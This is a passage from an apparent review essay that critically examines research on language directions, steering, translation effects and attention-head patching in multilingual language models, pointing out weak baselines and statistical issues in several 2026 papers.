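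A shared reference also makes directions look alike. Suppose the language means all have the same length and are roughly orthogonal, and $m_e$ is the mean of the reference language. The directions $m_a - m_e$ and $m_b - m_e$ both contain $-m_e$, so their dot product is about $\|m_e\|^2$. Each has a squared length of about $2\|m_e\|^2$, so their cosine is about 0.5. If the reference is instead the average of 32 languages, including both $a$ and $b$, the cosine is about −0.03. A cosine of 0.5 between the Japanese and Finnish directions would therefore be strong evidence of similarity if the reference were the 32-language average, but not if it were a single language.

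### Testing directions by steering

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) evaluates language directions by their effect on a model's output. It has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, machine-translated from English and then corrected by native speakers. For each target language, the model receives all 2,240 versions and should answer in the target language. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the relevance of the answers as rated by a second language model, so it is low if either is low. The difference-of-means directions are computed from 10 million tokens of web text per language, with the source language as the reference.

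| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English ("Respond in German") | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Difference of means | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Neurons specific to a language | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Weights of a probe | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 15.1 | 7.1 |

Contrary to the paper's abstract, the difference of means does not consistently beat every other method. It does so on average in Llama, but in Aya, a model built to be multilingual, instructing the model to use the language works better. Even in Llama, one of the two instructions did better for Tibetan, Maltese, Georgian, Kazakh, Swahili and Slovak. The paper also appears to choose the layer and strength for steering from results on the benchmark itself, while the instructions had nothing to tune.

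A method that does nothing still scores about 6, because 70 of the 2,240 questions (3.1%) are already in any given target language. Llama's 8.5 for steering into Tibetan and Aya's 7.1 for principal components are therefore hardly better than no effect. Llama also often ignores instructions. When told to respond in English, it did so 3.7% of the time, close to the 3.1% of questions that were already in English.

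LDA's poor result is informative because LDA starts from the same difference of means, then adjusts it for how the vectors vary within each language. The adjusted direction is the one that best separates the languages, which need not be the one that moves a vector from one language to another. The comparison is slightly uneven because the LDA directions came from only 100,000 tokens per language.

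*CLaS-Bench* concludes that language information concentrates in layers 16 to 32 of Llama's 32. The language directions are least similar to each other in layers 22 to 32, and most language-specific neurons are in layers 24 to 28. But probes identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14, and steering works well much earlier. In Llama's early layers, a strength of 1 was enough for a score above 80, whereas steering around layer 20 needed a strength of 5. Aya's best layer for steering was layer 4. Activation vectors usually grow longer with depth, so a fixed strength changes them proportionally less in later layers. The results are consistent with languages being easiest to separate in late layers but already possible to steer in early ones.

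The directions group by language family, with high cosines within the Romance, Germanic and Slavic families. The language-specific neurons also overlap mostly within families. *Multilingual Steering by Design* also found family groups at the layers it selected for steering. *CLaS-Bench* compares one vector per language, although its formula gives a different vector for each source language, and it doesn't specify the reference for this comparison. A shared reference raises the cosines of all pairs, so it is unlikely to have created the family groups, but it makes the cosines hard to interpret on their own.

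### Word pairs against random word pairs

Another way to define a language direction is to subtract words from their translations. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, did this for Qwen3-4B and two other models, with four Germanic and four Romance languages. They used the output vectors, one per token, which the model compares with its internal state to predict the next token. For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between translated words that are single tokens. They measured overlap with an inner product that adjusts for $\Sigma$, the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary:

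$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma'$$

They then projected each word pair's difference onto the average direction, leaving that pair out of the average. If it were included, every pair would get a positive score just for having contributed to the average. The baseline was the difference between two random words, which projected to about zero on average. Real translation pairs mostly projected to positive values. The effect was clear for English–French and German–English, and weaker for Dutch–Swedish but still different from the baseline.

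The baseline shows that a consistent difference between languages exists, but not that translations are needed to find it. In the additive picture, an English word and an unrelated French word also differ by the language offset, so the differences within such pairs would tend to point in a similar direction. A tougher baseline would pair unrelated words from the same two languages to show how much matching meanings adds.

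The weak result for Dutch and Swedish has at least three possible explanations. First, if the two languages have similar offsets, the difference between those offsets is small compared with the word-by-word remainder, and a projection onto the average direction will be less consistent. Close concepts scored lower in Mathewson's test of word steps for the same reason. Second, some words, such as "hand", are the same in both languages and may share a token, in which case their difference is exactly zero. The third possible explanation is the translations, because Marinov and colleagues took word lists for English, German, French and Spanish from a bilingual lexicon but used Google Translate for the other four languages.

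The 28 directions are not 28 independent findings. If every pair used the same words, then

$$(\text{Spanish} - \text{English}) - (\text{French} - \text{English}) = \text{Spanish} - \text{French}$$

and seven directions would determine all the others. Marinov and colleagues found that pairs without a language in common were nearly orthogonal, but they note that this can happen in any high-dimensional space after the covariance adjustment. They therefore emphasise the exceptions, which follow known relationships. For example, the Italian–Portuguese direction partly separates French text from Spanish text.

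They also report that the languages of a family form a simplex, a shape with one corner per language (a triangle for three languages, a tetrahedron for four). But any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so the shape alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy. Their finding that the simplex is roughly at right angles to the family's direction needs the same comparison with random directions.

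Adding these directions to the model's state shifted the probabilities of individual words as expected but gave little control over the generated text. The steering in *CLaS-Bench* was much more effective, perhaps because its directions came from running text and were applied before the output stage.

### English as the reference

Many studies compare every language with English. *From Neurons to Semantics* tested how much this choice affects its alignment score. The paper represents each sentence by which neurons are active, and the score is the share of sentences whose translation is the nearest match in both search directions. With English as the pivot, the scores' correlation with performance on three multilingual benchmarks was 0.96 on average. With French, Italian or German as the pivot, the correlation was 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, respectively.

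The choice of pivot changes the scores. Banjar, a language of Indonesia, scored 0.44 with Italian as the pivot and 0.22 with Gujarati. The correlations hold because all four pivots are well-resourced European languages, which probably rank the other languages similarly. A test with Gujarati as the pivot would be more demanding.

*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026) shows that English can be the wrong reference even when the scores are accurate. Said and Shock gave Google's Gemma 4 31B model 1,628 sentences about cities, languages, foods and landmarks in nine African languages. Half were about Africa and half about the West. As controls, they added Danish, Finnish and Quechua, an indigenous language of South America. In each language they computed the difference of means between the African and Western sentences, so this direction represents a contrast in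 content, not the language itself.

They first compared each language with English. At layer 19, the angle from the English direction was 26° for Danish, 42° for Finnish and 51° for Quechua, and it ranged from 50° for Wolof to 84° for Zulu among the African languages. The angle nearly separates the African languages from the others, but the other measures don't. For example, on the similarity left after the best rotation, Danish had the highest score (0.79) and Quechua the lowest (0.50), with every African language in between.

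They then compared the directions with each other, without English. At layer 19, the average cosine was 0.746 between two African languages and 0.345 between an African language and a control. African languages were significantly more alike at eight of the twelve layers tested.

The results are compatible because the angles two directions make with English barely constrain the angle between them. If those angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\alpha + \beta$ is at most 180°, the angle between the two directions can be anything from $|\alpha - \beta|$ to $\alpha + \beta$. The Swahili direction is at 75° to English and the Yoruba direction at 76°, so the cosine between them could be anywhere from −0.87 to 1.

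The regional grouping is less certain than its p-values suggest. Said and Shock acknowledge that the reported value for layer 19, about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, treats the language pairs as independent. A test that shuffles the language names has only 220 ways to choose three controls from twelve languages, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/220, or 0.0045. Correcting for twelve layers raises that to 0.055, so this test could not reach significance at any single layer, however large the gap. In a smaller comparison in another model, Aya Expanse 32B, with Finnish as the only control, the African languages were significantly more alike at two of eleven layers.

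### Is translated text neutral?

Said and Shock used English sentences translated by another model, and no person checked the translations. Many studies use parallel text because it keeps the topic constant, but translated Hausa may differ from what Hausa speakers write. If so, a direction derived from translated text would partly reflect the translation.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested this for sentiment in Hausa and Yoruba in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. For each language, they used four sets of 100 message pairs on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. Native speakers wrote one set without seeing any English. The other three were human translations of English pairs, machine translations of the same English pairs, and the native texts translated into English and back. They computed a sentiment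 direction from each set in four models, using either the last token or mean pooling, and compared it with the direction from the native text.

The text that had gone into English and back came closest to native text, with a median cosine of 0.756. Machine translation reached 0.398 and human translation only 0.338. These numbers need a baseline as well, because a direction from a few dozen pairs is noisy. The researchers therefore split the topics into halves many times and compared the directions from the two halves. With last-token vectors, the average cosine for native text was 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. A direction that doesn't agree with itself can't agree well with another. If two sources had the same true direction and independent noise, the expected cosine between them would be

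$$c^{*} = \sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_X)}, \qquad g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_X$ are the split-half agreements of the sources, and $g$ corrects for each half having only half the data. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, for example, the last-token agreements for Hausa were 0.703 for native text and 0.332 for human translation. The expected cosine is 0.64, and the measured one was 0.46.

| Source compared with native text | Median cosine | Below the expected cosine | Interval for the shortfall excludes zero |
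|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.338 | 13 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Machine translation | 0.398 | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Into English and back | 0.756 | 0 of 15 | |

(The totals differ because the formula fails when a split-half agreement is negative.)

Machine-translated text therefore often gives a direction that differs from the native one by more than noise would explain. Human translation has the lowest median, but its directions were also the least consistent with themselves in 14 of 15 cases, so the intervals are too wide to tell whether human translations are less like native text.

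Text translated into English and back exceeded the expected cosine every time. The formula assumes independent noise, but these texts derive from the native sentences, so both directions contain the same sampling noise and the 0.756 overstates their agreement. For the other two sources, the comparison understates it, because the native and English writers wrote different messages and a lower cosine reflects that difference in content as well as translation.

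Neither result applies directly to language directions estimated from millions of tokens, which are far less noisy. But averaging over more text removes only noise, so if translation changes Hausa systematically, a larger translated corpus will just give a more precise estimate of the direction for translated Hausa.

### Patching attention heads

A direction describes how two sets of vectors differ, while activation patching tests which parts of a model produce a difference in its output. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes the method as overwriting the model's internal state during one prompt with the state from another. The effect on the output shows what the replaced part contributes. Ravisankar and colleagues used a version of this method, inserting the vector of an English question while the model processed its French translation.

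Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, used patching to test whether six models use the same components for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages. They patched attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that move information between tokens. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject in the tested forms. In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish it doesn't, and in English it does only in the third person singular.

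A Spanish prompt gives the verb *meter* ("to put") and a pronoun, and the model completes the verb. The correct form is *meto* after *yo* ("I") and *metes* after *tú* ("you"), so only the ending differs. To find the attention heads that matter for the *tú* form, the researchers ran the *yo* prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the *tú* prompt, and measured how far the prediction moved towards *-es*. They repeated this for every head to map the important heads in each language, then correlated the maps between languages, ignoring whether a head helped or hindered the prediction.

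They measured the movement in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the rise in the logit of *-es*, which is the model's raw score for that token. Minimal-pair recovery uses the competing ending as a reference. With $\Delta$ for the logit of *-es* minus the logit of *-o*, it is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{yo}}{\Delta_{t\acute{u}} - \Delta_{yo}}$$

which is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if it restores the full preference for *-es*. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The two measures can disagree about which heads matter. Suppose one head raises both endings by 2, and another raises *-es* by 1 and lowers *-o* by 1. Target-logit recovery gives 2 and 1, so the first head looks more important. Minimal-pair recovery gives 0 to the first head, because it does nothing to choose between the endings.

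Among the 24 languages that inflect, the maps were more alike with minimal-pair recovery. Their mean correlation was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the grammatical persons compared. Sharing therefore looks strongest when the contrast isolates the inflection. With target-logit recovery, the only measure that also works for languages without inflection, inflecting languages resembled each other much more than they resembled the other four. In all six models, English was more similar to the inflecting languages when the verb took the third-person ending.

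Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share components when languages need the same grammatical operation. But the low similarity for Chinese or Swedish may have a simpler explanation. The Swedish verb is *talar* after every pronoun, so swapping the pronoun may barely change the prediction, and the map would then be mostly noise. Noisy maps don't correlate with each other or with other maps, and the four languages did have low similarity among themselves. English without its third-person ending has the same problem. The pattern may therefore reflect which languages have an effect to measure, rather than where models use different components.

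The paper also reports that heads important in two languages divide their attention among the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.93. But most of the attention goes to the rest of the prompt in every language, which makes any two profiles look alike. Even the average profiles of inflecting and non-inflecting languages, which the paper presents as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

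*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the kind of baseline that would help here. It trained interventions on a grammatical pattern in one language, such as agreement in English, and tested them on the same pattern in other languages. Their effect across languages was consistently larger than that of control interventions trained on random labels or on other grammatical patterns. Gidi and colleagues could get a similar baseline by patching the same heads on an unrelated task. Comparing the maps from two sets of verbs in one language would give a ceiling against which to judge the 0.59.
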